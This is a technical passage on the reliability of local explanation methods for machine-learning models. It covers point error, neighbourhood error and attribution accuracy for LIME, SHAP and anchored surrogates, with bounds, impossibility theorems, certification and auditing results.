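Passing the test does not show that the numbers are Shapley values either. SHAP's tree explainer has a fast approximation, due to Saabas, that considers only one ordering of the features. According to the documentation, it gives too much weight to the lower splits in a tree. For example, a decision tree for the AND might split on the first feature and then on the second. If all four combinations are equally common, the average output is 1/4 at the top of the tree, 1/2 when the first feature is present, and 1 when both are. The approximation credits each feature with the change at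 its own split, which gives 1/4 and 1/2, whereas the Shapley values are 3/8 and 3/8. Both pairs add up to 3/4, the output minus its average, so both would pass.

### The case for anchored surrogates

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) argue that a linear explanation should match the model at the explained point and also be short. They code each feature as 1 or −1 and look for a vector of coefficients w with

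w · ξ = f(ξ) and at most k non-zero coefficients, including the intercept.

They call the first condition anchoring. In one of their examples, a model sets a loan applicant's interest rate at 8%. A low debt ratio contributes −3 percentage points and a short credit history contributes +11. The applicant can read these numbers as a breakdown of the rate because they add up to it.

Koriche and colleagues judge an explanation by its *relevance error*. This is the average of the loss ¼(f(z) − f(ξ))² over all inputs z that score the same as ξ under the explanation, meaning that w · z = w · ξ. For a classifier that outputs 1 or −1, it is the probability that such an input gets a different class from ξ. In the loan example, it measures how much the rates of applicants with the same debt and credit entries differ from 8%.

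The inputs z come from a distribution that flips each feature of ξ independently with probability e^(−σ)/(1 + e^(−σ)). Here σ measures how tightly the samples cluster around ξ. At σ = 0 each feature flips half the time, and at σ = 1 about 27% of the time.

Minimising the relevance error is intractable in general. Koriche and colleagues prove that for neural networks the problem is NP^PP-hard, which is believed to be considerably worse than NP-hard. They therefore minimise the neighbourhood error, with the same factor of ¼, and prove that for anchored explanations

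relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × neighbourhood error.

To prove this, let A be the set of inputs with w · z = w · ξ. The surrogate makes the same prediction for all of them, and anchoring ensures that this prediction is f(ξ). The surrogate's average loss on A is therefore the relevance error. Losses outside A cannot be negative, so the neighbourhood error is at least the probability of A times the relevance error. A includes every input that agrees with ξ on the features in the explanation, and these inputs together have a probability of at least (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k).

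With k = 5, the factor in the bound is 32 at σ = 0, about 4.8 at σ = 1, 1.9 at σ = 2 and 1.3 at σ = 3. The converse does not hold, because an explanation can have a small relevance error and still fit the rest of the neighbourhood badly.

When features are equally weighted and coded as 1 and −1, and both fits include the same set of k coefficients, anchoring raises the mean squared error by e²/k, where e is the ordinary fit's point error. The table shows this for the AND with outputs 0 and 1 and without the factor of ¼. The slope is the change in the surrogate's prediction when a feature goes from absent to present.

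| Surrogate for the AND | Each slope | Point error | Neighbourhood error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/16 |
| Anchored at the explained point | 2/3 | 0 | 1/12 |
| KernelSHAP, anchored there and at (0,0) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |

The misfit has not gone away. Anchoring moves it from the explained point to the other inputs.

### Anchored surrogates against LIME and MAPLE

Koriche and colleagues tested their explanations on 16 tabular data sets. They trained a neural network on each and explained ten predictions per network, with k = 5, σ = 1 and 5,000 samples. They used two algorithms, one that searches for the exact optimum and a fast approximation called Iterative Hard Thresholding, which gave nearly the same results. They compared both with LIME and with MAPLE, a local linear method that uses a random forest to weight samples.

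LIME had a non-zero point error in all 160 explanations. The error's average size ranged from 0.026 on one data set to 0.783 on another, for outputs between −1 and 1. In 7 of the 80 classification tasks, the error exceeded 1, which is enough to put the surrogate's prediction on the wrong side of zero and so in the wrong class. MAPLE missed the model's output in 84% of the tasks. It also used hundreds of features on some inputs, so Koriche and colleagues left it out of the comparison of relevance errors.

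On several data sets, LIME fitted the neighbourhood better than the anchored surrogates. This advantage increased with LIME's point error (correlation 0.92), as one would expect if it came from not enforcing the anchoring condition. In 56 of the 160 tasks, LIME fitted worse than the anchored solver.

Relevance errors were generally lower with anchoring. LIME's error was higher than the exact solver's on 15 of the 16 data sets and equal on the other. The median ratio of LIME's error to the solver's was 1.3, but on a credit approval data set LIME's error was 0.043 and the solver's was 0.007. When Koriche and colleagues varied σ between 0 and 1.75 on four data sets, LIME's relevance error stayed about 1.2 to 1.6 times as high as the solver's. On the same four data sets, anchored explanations fitted to 100 samples had lower relevance errors than LIME explanations fitted to 100,000.

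Ten predictions per data set is a small sample, and the results vary widely between inputs. On the census data set Adult, for example, LIME averaged 0.136 (standard deviation 0.159) and the solver averaged 0.094 (standard deviation 0.095). Still, a disadvantage on 15 of 16 data sets is hard to explain by chance.

For the anchored surrogates, the ratio of relevance error to neighbourhood error never exceeded 1.95, well below the bound of 4.8. LIME's ratio reached 5.2 on one data set because the bound does not cover surrogates with a nonzero point error.

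To guarantee that the approximate algorithm comes within 0.01 on Adult, the theorem requires on the order of 10¹¹ samples. Koriche and colleagues compare this with the roughly 10³ that sufficed in practice, although on Adult the error levelled off only at 5,000. As with the bounds for image LIME, most of the gap arises because the guarantee has to cover the worst case.

### Why anchoring may have helped

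Under Koriche and colleagues' definition of relevance error, the missing anchor cannot directly cause LIME's higher error, although they attribute the error to it. Changing the intercept adds the same amount to w · z and w · ξ, so the same inputs remain indistinguishable from ξ. We could therefore shift the intercept of every LIME explanation until its point error was zero without changing its relevance error.

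The difference must therefore come from the features and coefficients that the methods select. Anchoring can influence this choice. In the equal-weight case, the extra term (point error)²/k penalises sets of features that leave a large point error. So an anchored fit tends to select features that push the output towards f(ξ), while an ordinary fit also keeps features that push strongly the other way. Holding features fixed is more likely to keep the output near f(ξ) if they push towards it.

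If this explanation is right, LIME's point error contains some information about its choice of features. Koriche and colleagues did not test this directly, because they plotted LIME's point errors against its advantage in neighbourhood error, not its relevance errors.

A low relevance error is also weak evidence that the coefficients are right, because it depends only on which inputs the explanation fails to separate from ξ. For the AND with features s₁ and s₂ coded as 1 and −1, the surrogate 3 − s₁ − s₂ correctly predicts 1 at (1,1) and predicts a different value everywhere else. Its point error and relevance error are therefore both zero, but both slopes have the wrong sign. The algorithms of Koriche and colleagues would not return this surrogate, but only because they also fit the neighbourhood, where its error is about 130 times that of the best anchored surrogate. Their experiments do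 not compare coefficients with a gradient or any other target, so they don't show whether anchoring makes attributions more accurate.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to f(ξ) minus the model's average output over a baseline, which can be a data set or a single reference input. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages the model's gradients along a straight line from the baseline to ξ, then multiplies each feature's average gradient by that feature's change from the baseline. If we take the average output as the intercept,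 completeness is equivalent to a point error of zero.

The theorems concern a user who wants to know how the output changes when a feature moves by up to some distance δ from its current value. They need two assumptions:

- The baseline includes some values of the feature outside this range.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with straight lines outside it. Neural networks with the common ReLU activation, which are made of linear pieces, satisfy this if they are large enough.

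Under these assumptions, for any behaviour inside the range and any number, some model has that behaviour and receives that number as its attribution.

For example, suppose a model f has one feature, which is 1 at the explained point and 0 at the baseline. Completeness alone then fixes the feature's attribution at f(1) − f(0).

| Model | Attribution at 1 | Output as the feature rises from 1 |
|---|---|---|
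| x | 1 | rises |
| 3x up to x = 0.5, then 2 − x | 1 | falls |
| 2 − x | −1 | falls |

The first two models have the same attribution, but their outputs move in opposite directions. The last two are identical above 0.5 but have attributions of opposite sign, because the attribution also depends on the distant baseline. All three have a point error of zero.

Bilodeau and colleagues then consider any rule that uses the attribution to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling. They prove that the rule's worst success rate among rising models and its worst among falling models add up to at most 1. Flipping a coin and ignoring the attribution also gives a total of 1.

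A worst case could be rare, so they also calculated how often the attribution and the gradient have opposite signs for the simple models axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, for a baseline with mean zero on which xⁿ averages between 1/2 and 1, this happens for more than a quarter of the models. One of them is x² − x, which is increasing at x = 1 but receives a negative attribution.

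### How far the theorems reach

Linear models do not satisfy the second assumption, and Bilodeau and colleagues say that attribution methods usually describe them correctly. The result still holds if the models' slopes have an upper limit, so smoothness alone does not exempt a model. Their proof covers the common version of SHAP, which treats features as independent when it fills in absent ones. They expect a similar result for the conditional version but did not prove it.

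They also tested whether trained networks behave better than the worst case. On five tabular and three image data sets, they measured how well attribution methods predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients and LIME, sampled close to the explained point and with no anchor, did much better on some of the tabular tasks. No method did well on the images.

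A defender of SHAP could reply that it should not be judged by the first of these questions. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP value of feature j as aⱼ(ξⱼ − μⱼ), the slope times the feature's distance from its mean. If the slope is 10 and the feature is one unit below its mean, the SHAP value is −10. The negative sign is correct because the feature's low value pulls the prediction below average, but in the experiment it would be taken to mean that raising the feature lowers the output. For a linear model whose features are spread symmetrically around their means, that interpretation would be wrong half the time.

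The objection explains some of SHAP's poor results, but it doesn't help people who take a near-zero attribution to mean that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose authors concluded from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. But in the linear model, a feature at its mean gets a SHAP value of zero however steep its slope.

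The theorems do not apply to the anchored surrogates of Koriche and colleagues, which match f(ξ) but are not complete. In the AND example with the ±1 coding, the anchored surrogate's two features contribute 1/3 each, or 2/3 in total, but the output minus its average is 3/4. These surrogates' exemption from the impossibility result does not show that their coefficients are accurate.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. Suppose a model's output never changes faster than its input, and a user wants to know whether changing ten features by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 random queries within that range would detect such a change with over 90% probability and never produce a false positive. For a single feature, a few queries are enough.

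## Does error over the whole neighbourhood bound the error of the attributions?

Error over the whole neighbourhood constrains the surrogate's slopes, because a surrogate with the wrong slopes must give different predictions from the model somewhere in the neighbourhood. The point error doesn't, because it compares the surrogate with the model at only one input. How tightly the neighbourhood error constrains the slopes depends on whether we want them to match the model's gradient, the effect of a finite change or the limit coefficients.

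### The gradient of a smooth model

Let h(x) = g(x) − f(x) be the gap between surrogate and model, so that h(ξ) is the point error. Suppose that |h(x)| ≤ ε everywhere in a ball of radius r around the explained point ξ, and that the model's gradient is L-Lipschitz, meaning the gradients at two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them.

Let v = w − ∇f(ξ) be the slope error. We can measure how much the gap changes along a straight line through ξ in the direction of v, from a distance t on one side to a distance t on the other. At ξ, the gap grows at a rate of ‖v‖ along this line. At a distance s from ξ, it grows at a rate of at least ‖v‖ − Ls, because the surrogate's slopes are constant and the model's gradient changes by at most Ls. Adding up these rates gives

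h(ξ + tu) − h(ξ − tu) ≥ 2t‖v‖ − Lt²,

where u is the unit vector in the direction of v. The left-hand side is at most 2ε, so ‖v‖ ≤ ε/t + Lt/2. The right-hand side of this inequality is smallest at t = √(2ε/L). If the ball is large enough to contain the whole line, then

‖w − ∇f(ξ)‖ ≤ √(2εL) for r ≥ √(2ε/L).

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1, the slopes are within about 0.14 of the gradient if the ball has a radius of at least 0.14. Halving this bound requires a gap four times smaller. If the radius is below 0.14, we have to use t = r, and the bound gets worse. At r = 0.01 it is 1.005, which is useless if the slopes themselves are around 1.

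This is a local version of the Landau–Kolmogorov inequality. For a function h on the whole real line, that inequality gives max|h′|² ≤ 2 · max|h| · max|h″|. Here L takes the place of max|h″|.

The bound does not include the point error, and a point error of zero does not improve it. For example, the surrogate g(x) = 0 and the model f(x) = 0.141x − x|x|/2 have a point error of zero at the explained point, x = 0. They differ by at most 0.01 for all x between −0.141 and 0.141, and L is 1. The slope error is still 0.141, the largest that the bound allows.

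For a given ε, a larger point error gives a tighter bound on the slope error. If we follow the gap from ξ only in the direction in which it grows in size, the same argument gives ‖v‖ ≤ √(2L(ε − |h(ξ)|)). With a point error of 0.0075 and the same ε and L, the slope error is at most 0.07 instead of 0.14. A gap that is already close to its maximum at ξ cannot be growing quickly there. But a large point error also rules out a small ε.

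### Where this guarantee fails

A random forest has no finite L, because its output is constant between splits and jumps at each one. Suppose a forest has learned the line f(x) = x as a staircase with steps of 0.02. A surrogate with a slope of 1 is off by at most 0.01, but the forest's gradient is zero wherever it exists, so the slope error is 1 however finely the forest divides the range. Neural networks with ReLU activations also have no finite L, because their gradient jumps where two linear pieces meet.

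A smooth model can have a very large L. The model f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, and with standard normal samples its surrogate has a slope of 1 and an R² above 0.9999. But the gradient at x = 0 is 2, so the surrogate's slope is off by 1. This error is within the bound of 1.41 given by L = 100. Someone who can only query a model cannot rule out such ripples between the queried inputs.

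In both examples, the gradient is probably not the right target. Few users care about the slope of a stair or a ripple, and the surrogate describes the overall trend well.

A more practical difficulty is that the bound needs the largest gap, while LIME reports an average of squared gaps. An average of 0.0001 could come from a gap of 0.01 everywhere or from a gap of 1 on a ten-thousandth of the total weight. This small share can lie right around the explained point. With ten independent standard normal features centred on ξ, about 0.017% of the weight lies within a distance of 1 of ξ, so a surrogate that was wrong by 1 throughout this ball would add 0.00017 to the neighbourhood error.

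### The effect of a finite change

Bounding the error for finite changes doesn't require smoothness. If the surrogate is within ε of the model at two inputs, its prediction of the change in output between them is off by at most 2ε. In the staircase example, the surrogate predicts that raising x by 0.5 raises the output by 0.5, and the true change is between 0.48 and 0.52. If the change starts at the explained point, the error is at most ε plus the size of the point error, so the bound falls to ε when the point error is zero.

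There is an exact result for averages too. The surrogate's error in predicting the change from ξ to x is the gap at x minus the gap at ξ. If we square this difference and average it over the neighbourhood, the cross term vanishes, because the gaps of a least-squares fit with an intercept average to zero, and we get

mean squared error of predicted changes = neighbourhood error + (point error)².

For the logical AND with equal weights, this gives 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8. The errors we found earlier give the same result. They were 1/2 for removing either feature alone and zero for removing both or neither, so the mean squared error is (1/4 + 1/4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1/8.

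The formula also gives a different verdict on the two polynomials from earlier, again with standard normal samples around zero.

| Model | Slope error at 0 | Neighbourhood error | Squared point error | Sum | Mean squared change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + 5x² | 0 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 76 |
| −x + x³ | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

The surrogate for x + 5x² matches the gradient exactly at the explained point, but its squared error in predicting changes is almost as large as if it had predicted no change at all. The surrogate for −x + x³ has a slope of the wrong sign at the explained point but predicts changes somewhat better. So if attributions are judged by how well they predict changes, both errors matter, and a small error at the point cannot make up for a large error over the neighbourhood.

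This average covers only the changes that the sampling produces. When image LIME splits a picture into ten superpixels, only 10 of the 1,024 possible combinations have exactly one superpixel missing. The average therefore mostly reflects errors when about half the picture is removed, and a surrogate can have a low average error while mispredicting what happens when a user covers one superpixel. The relevance bound for anchored surrogates does not apply to such single-feature effects either.

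### The distance to the limit coefficients

If we compare the coefficients with LIME's limit coefficients, least squares gives an exact relation. Let Q(β) be the neighbourhood error of a surrogate with coefficients β, averaged over unlimited samples, and let β* be the limit coefficients of an unpenalised fit. The error of β on a sample z is

f − zᵀβ = (f − zᵀβ*) − zᵀ(β − β*).

When we square this and take the average, the cross term disappears, because the normal equations make the errors of the best fit uncorrelated with every feature. What remains is

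Q(β) = Q(β*) + (β − β*)ᵀΣ(β − β*), with Σ = E[zzᵀ].

Q(β*) is the smallest achievable error, which is pure misfit. The other term, the *excess*, is the price of using β instead of β*. If λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the excess is at least λ_min times the squared distance between the two vectors, so

‖β − β*‖² ≤ excess / λ_min.

This bound holds for any model, including forests, but it depends on the excess, and the software reports only the total error. For the AND, the best possible surrogate has a neighbourhood error of 1/16 and no excess. A user who sees 1/16 and does not know how much of it is misfit can only conclude that the pair of slopes lies within 1/2 of its limit. That tells the user very little, because both slopes are themselves 1/2.

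Even a tiny excess allows large coefficient errors if the features are strongly correlated. Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. Then

Σ = [1, 0.99; 0.99, 1],

with eigenvalues 1.99 and 0.01. An excess of 0.0001 allows a coefficient error of √(0.0001/0.01) = 0.1. Raising one coefficient and lowering the other by the same amount hardly affects the predictions, because the two features nearly always move together. The table shows four surrogates for the model f = x₁, which ignores x₂.

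| Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ | Excess | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The last surrogate attributes everything to the feature that the model doesn't use, and its R² is still 0.98. If x₁ and x₂ are equal at the explained point, all four surrogates also have a point error of zero.

Plain least squares with enough samples would return the top row, but a ridge penalty pulls the coefficients towards an even split. With samples of total weight 100 and the default penalty of 1, the coefficients are about 0.75 and 0.25, with an R² of 0.999. LIME's default samplers for images and tables draw the features independently, which largely avoids the problem. The problem is more serious for surrogates fitted to real data, where features such as height and weight, or income and rent, rise together.

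We can use the total error to rank surrogates, although it can't show that any one of them is reliable. Two surrogates evaluated on the same neighbourhood have the same misfit, so the difference between their errors is exactly the difference between their excesses. It is better to compare them on fresh samples, because each surrogate has already adapted to the samples used to fit it.

### What R² indicates about reruns

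More samples reduce the excess, as the concentration bounds for LIME imply, but the misfit affects how quickly the coefficients converge. Each run draws slightly different samples, so the misfit shifts the coefficients by slightly different amounts.

For n equally weighted samples, the standard regression formula for the run-to-run standard deviation of a slope is approximately

SD(wⱼ) ≈ √((1 − R²)/n) · SD(f)/SD(xⱼ) · 1/√(1 − Rⱼ²).

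SD(f) and SD(xⱼ) are the standard deviations of the model's output and of feature j over the neighbourhood. Rⱼ² measures how well the other features predict feature j, and is zero when the features are independent. For the AND with 1,000 samples, R² is 2/3 and the formula gives a standard error of 0.016. This agrees with the 95% interval for each slope from a Bayesian surrogate, which is 0.47 to 0.53.

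In this sense, R² does indicate reproducibility. With everything else equal, raising R² from 0.5 to 0.99 makes the slopes about seven times as steady, which would otherwise take 50 times as many samples. But R² is only one factor in the formula. A correlation of 0.99 between two features multiplies the noise by seven and cancels the gain. R² also does not depend on the number of samples, so an R² of 2/3 can accompany very unstable slopes after eight samples and very stable ones after 100,000.

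The formula also assumes that the squared gaps are about equally large throughout the neighbourhood. For x + 5x² with 5,000 samples, it gives a standard deviation of 0.10 for the slope, but the actual value is 0.22, because the largest gaps occur at the extreme values of x, which influence the slope most. With few samples, the R² the software prints can also be too high. A surrogate with 50 features and an intercept can fit 51 samples perfectly, however poorly it fits the model elsewhere.

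### Error bounds for Shapley regression

KernelSHAP's regression has an advantage over LIME's because its weights determine λ_min, so the constant that links the excess to the attribution error is known in advance. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) used this to train a network that produces Shapley values directly. Vision transformers are image models that divide a picture into patches, typically 196. For these models, KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 samples to converge on a single explanation, whereas the trained network needs one pass.

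Covert and colleagues trained the explainer without showing it any correct Shapley values. They rewarded it for attributions that add up to the right total and predict the model's output on random subsets of patches, with subsets drawn according to the Shapley weights. The training loss ℒ is thus a neighbourhood error averaged over many images. They proved that

average attribution error ≤ √(2H · (ℒ − ℒ*)),

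where the attribution error is the distance between the estimated and exact Shapley values, ℒ* is the loss of the exact values, and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1) for d patches.

This is the least-squares bound again, with λ_min = 1/(2H). H grows only logarithmically with the number of patches, so 2H is only 11.7 for 196 patches. If the excess loss is 0.0001, the average attribution error is therefore at most 0.034 for all the patches together.

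For a single image, the inequality for the squared error is an equality. Both sets of attributions have the same total, so their differences add up to zero, and the regression penalises all such differences of the same size equally. For the AND, the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2, with a loss of 1/4 over the two single-feature subsets. The attributions 1 and 0 have the same total but a loss of 1/2, which is 1/4 higher. With d = 2, H is 1, and the formula gives √(2 · 1/4) ≈ 0.71, which equals the distance between the two sets of attributions.

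Perfect attributions thus have a loss of 1/4 here, and finding ℒ* generally requires computing the exact Shapley values. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the bound unattractive as a measure of quality, and recommend using the loss to choose between explainers instead. The six designs they compared on one data set had validation losses between 4.309 and 4.332. If ℒ* were 4.30, the worst design would have about 1.9 times the typical attribution error of the best. If ℒ* were 4.00, its error would be only about 4% larger. The ranking is the same either way, but we can't tell from the losses how accurate even the best design is.

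Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, deal with the sampling noise in a single explanation. KernelSHAP oversamples very small and very large subsets. Their method, Leverage SHAP, instead makes every subset size equally likely and then corrects the weights. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − η, a number of model evaluations of order

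d · log(d/η) + d/(αη)

is enough to bring the regression error within a fraction α of its minimum. The attributions φ̂ then satisfy

‖φ̂ − φ‖² ≤ αγ‖φ‖²,

where φ contains the exact Shapley values and γ is the misfit divided by the variation that these values explain. We can also write γ as (1 − R²)/R², if R² is the share of the variation that the exact values explain after we subtract an equal split of the total. With α = 0.1, the guaranteed error is about 11% of the length of φ for an R² of 0.9, 32% for 0.5 and 95% for 0.1.

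Misfit therefore makes Shapley estimates noisier, as it does LIME's slopes. The point error does not show this because it is zero in every run. Musco and Witter tested the prediction on tree models, whose exact Shapley values can be computed. All the regression-based estimators became less accurate as γ increased, so the dependence appears in practice as well as in the proof. On average, Leverage SHAP had half the error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the SHAP library. On a data set about communities, with ten evaluations per feature, the mean squared error relative to ‖φ‖² was 1.4% for Leverage SHAP, 2.3% for the optimised KernelSHAP and 11.8% for the basic version.

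Their released code fixes the number of subsets of each size. They expect the theorem to hold for that variant but have not proved it. They also report that Tyler Chen and colleagues (2025) have since proved guarantees of this type for KernelSHAP itself.

All these bounds concern the distance between the attributions and the Shapley values. They do not reduce the gap between the Shapley values and the effect of changing a feature, and the impossibility theorems depend on that gap.

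### Certifying a neighbourhood with queries

The gradient bound requires a limit on the gap at every input in a region, but a user can only query some of them. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) looks for the largest cube around the explained point in which the gap stays below a threshold. Its algorithm tests a cube with up to Q queries, then tries a larger cube if it found no violation and a smaller one if it did. The simplest version places the queries at random. A second clusters them around randomly chosen inputs. A third starts the same way, then adds queries around the chosen inputs that have given the worst results so far.

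With Q random queries, the probability of missing the area where the gap is within a chosen margin of its maximum is at most exp(−QF), where F is that area's share of the tested region. If F is 1%, then 1,000 queries miss the area less than once in 20,000 attempts. If F is 0.001%, they miss it 99% of the time. Such small shares are common in high dimensions. With ten features, a corner that spans a fifth of the cube's width in each direction contains a ten-millionth of the cube's volume. F is also unknown, and Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the same queries, so the certificate is only as reliable as this estimate.

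If the model's output changes by at most l times the distance between two inputs, part of the region needs no queries, because a surrogate with zero point error is off by at most (‖w‖ + l) times the distance from ξ. Any point error adds to this bound. The point error therefore guarantees something about the neighbourhood, but not much about the slopes. For example, with ‖w‖ = l = 1 and zero point error, the gap is guaranteed to stay within 0.01 only up to a distance of 0.005 from ξ. In a ball of that radius, the gradient bound for L = 1 allows a slope error of 2, which is no improvement, since two vectors of length at most 1 cannot differ by more than 2.

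Dhurandhar and colleagues also compared LIME with SHAP, using a maximum gap of 0.25. SHAP typically matched the model exactly at the explained point, but LIME's regions were usually much larger, so a smaller point error did not reliably mean a better fit nearby. For one applicant in the credit data set HELOC, LIME had the larger region despite a point error of 0.13, and the two methods disagreed about the most important feature. For another applicant, LIME's point error exceeded 0.25, so only SHAP had a region. These regions do not put a tight limit on the gradient error, because a gap of 0.25 would allow a slope error of 0.71 even for a smooth model with L = 1, and the HELOC model consists of boosted trees, which are not smooth.

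They then checked whether the regions indicate where an explanation remains valid. For 22 examples, they compared the certified LIME explanation with new explanations for other inputs. The top five features overlapped by 85% for inputs inside the region and 77% for random inputs outside it. The difference is modest, and at least some of it may be because the inputs inside are closer to the original example.

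Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, relax the requirement. They look for a box in which, with 99% confidence, the gap stays below ε in at least 99% of the volume. They draw random inputs from the box and accept it only if the gap is below ε at every one. Since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01, 459 inputs are enough, whatever the number of features or the size of the box. When the algorithm tests many boxes in turn, it makes each test stricter so that the overall risk of a false guarantee stays below 1%.

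The remaining 1% can include the explained point and the area around it. With ten features, a smaller box in the centre, 63% as wide in every direction, has only 1% of the volume, so the surrogate could fail everywhere inside it and the guarantee would still hold. In practice, the measured share was usually around 99.99%, which is higher than required.

Testing a given box is easy, but finding the largest one can be hard. Havasi and colleagues prove that for d features it can take on the order of d choose d/2 evaluations, which is 252 for ten features and about 155 million for 30. Their algorithm finds a large box, though not necessarily the largest, by starting with intervals for single features and gradually combining them. For linear surrogates of random forests, it needed from 16,000 evaluations on a data set with four features to 245,000 on one with 30. LIME uses 5,000 samples by default.

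The boxes can reveal a misleading attribution. Havasi and colleagues took surrogates that gave one feature zero weight and compared them with two models, one that ignored the feature and one that used it. The box was much narrower along this feature when the model used it. The test favoured the method, because they had excluded inputs for which changing the feature made too little difference to contradict the surrogate. One box was narrow even though the attribution was right, because the algorithm does not always find the largest box. A narrow box may therefore only reflect an incomplete search, but a wide one is good evidence that the surrogate's predictions hold along a feature.

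### Auditing without queries

A rejected job applicant or a consumer group usually cannot query the model at inputs they choose. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor who sees only a random collection of cases, each with the model's decision and a local explanation. The explanation consists of a region and a simple classifier that is supposed to match the model there. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations are bad, meaning that the simple classifier disagrees with the model on more than a chosen share of the data in its region.

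To check an explanation, the auditor needs other data points from the same region. If a region contains one person in a million, a collection of 100,000 people will usually contain nobody else from it. Let λ be the share of the data in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, in the worst case, the number of data points an auditor needs grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. They also describe an auditing procedure that needs at most a number proportional to 1/λ, apart from logarithmic factors.

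The constants leave a wide range for the number of cases an auditor needs. With λ = 10⁻⁹ and a tolerance of 0.01, the lower bound in the proof is about 74,000 cases. With fewer cases, any auditor will be wrong at least a third of the time for some model and some set of explanations. If a bad explanation is one that fails on 10% of its region, the formula for the auditing procedure gives around 10¹⁵ cases, even without its constants.

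Regions can easily be this small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider data on three concentric spheres, where the model assigns the middle sphere to one class and the other two to the other class. For any ball around a point on the outer sphere, either a linear explanation misclassifies at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one data point in a billion. In larger balls, the spheres curve too much for a linear explanation to match the model closely.

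A provider could go further and shrink each region to the explained point alone. The simple classifier would then only have to match the model's decision at that point, which it can always do, so the explanation would pass without revealing anything more than that decision.

The lower bound does not apply to an auditor who can choose the queries. Such an auditor can test a box with 459 inputs, whether the box contains a tenth of the data or a billionth. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore argue for giving auditors more access to the model. They consider agreement within the region necessary but not sufficient for trusting an explanation. Their framework does not cover Shapley values, which have no clear region or local classifier to test.

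## What have experiments found?

The constructed examples so far prove that a small point error can accompany misleading attributions, but they cannot show how often this happens with real models. Finding out requires measuring the surrogate's error and the quality of its attributions on the same inputs. Few studies have done both, and they mostly report averages over many inputs. Much of the evidence concerns reproducibility, which is the easiest quality to measure because there is no need for a correct answer to compare against.

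### Point error and agreement between reruns

Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, introduced LEAF, a Python framework that scores linear explanations of classifiers. One of its scores, *local concordance*, is the point error in another form:

local concordance = max(0, 1 − |g(ξ) − f(ξ)|).

A score of 1 means the surrogate matches the model's probability exactly, and a score of 0.9 means it is off by 0.1. The surrogate contains only the K features that the user sees. LEAF measures reproducibility by repeating the explanation and averaging the Jaccard index of the selected features. This index ignores the coefficients, so two runs that select the same features count as identical even if they rank them in opposite orders.

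In one example, a random forest uses ten personality traits to predict whether someone frequently consumes caffeine, and it gives one person a probability of 0.72. Amparore and colleagues explained this prediction 50 times with LIME and 50 times with KernelSHAP, using 5,000 samples per run and keeping the top four features.

| | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Local concordance | 0.78 | 0.949 |
| Average size of the point error | 0.22 | 0.051 |
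| Fit over the neighbourhood (F1 score) | 0.762 | 0.375 |
| Selected features over 50 runs | vary | always the same |

KernelSHAP had the smaller point error and was also more reproducible, but these results have separate causes, so they don't support the hint from 2020. KernelSHAP was reproducible because, with only ten features, it could evaluate every combination and had no sampling noise. Its small point error comes from showing the user only the top four attributions. The intercept and all ten attributions add up to 0.72, while the intercept and the top four add up to 0.67. The missing 0.05 is the sum of the six hidden attributions. Dropping them leaves the other four unchanged, so those four are exactly as accurate as they were when the point error was zero.

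SHAP lost its advantage on three data sets with 15, 30 and 279 features, where it had to sample combinations of features. The features it selected varied between runs, and its local concordance was also limited. Amparore and colleagues concluded that SHAP is not generally more stable than LIME.

They also compared six types of model on the caffeine data, with 100 inputs each. LIME had low concordance for a nearest-neighbour classifier, a neural network and a support vector machine, even when it kept more features. It was highly stable only for the linear and logistic models. So the types of model with large point errors also tended to have unstable explanations. The forest is a partial exception because it was not among the models with low concordance, but LIME was not highly stable on it.

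A likely reason for the pattern is that a strongly non-linear model increases both the misfit and the noise that misfit adds to the coefficients. But someone explaining a particular neural network needs to know whether the explanations of that network with large point errors are also the unstable ones, and averages per model cannot show this. The link between non-linearity and instability was also loose. On a heart-risk data set, explanations tended to become less stable as the neural networks grew, but not steadily, and some of the simpler networks also had unstable explanations.

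### R² and agreement between reruns

In 2020, Giorgio Visani and colleagues proposed stability indices for LIME, which measure whether repeated runs select the same features and whether the confidence intervals of their coefficients overlap. The same group's OptiLIME treats fit and stability as competing goals. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) describes OptiLIME as a framework that optimises the kernel width for the trade-off between the two but needs a lot of computation.

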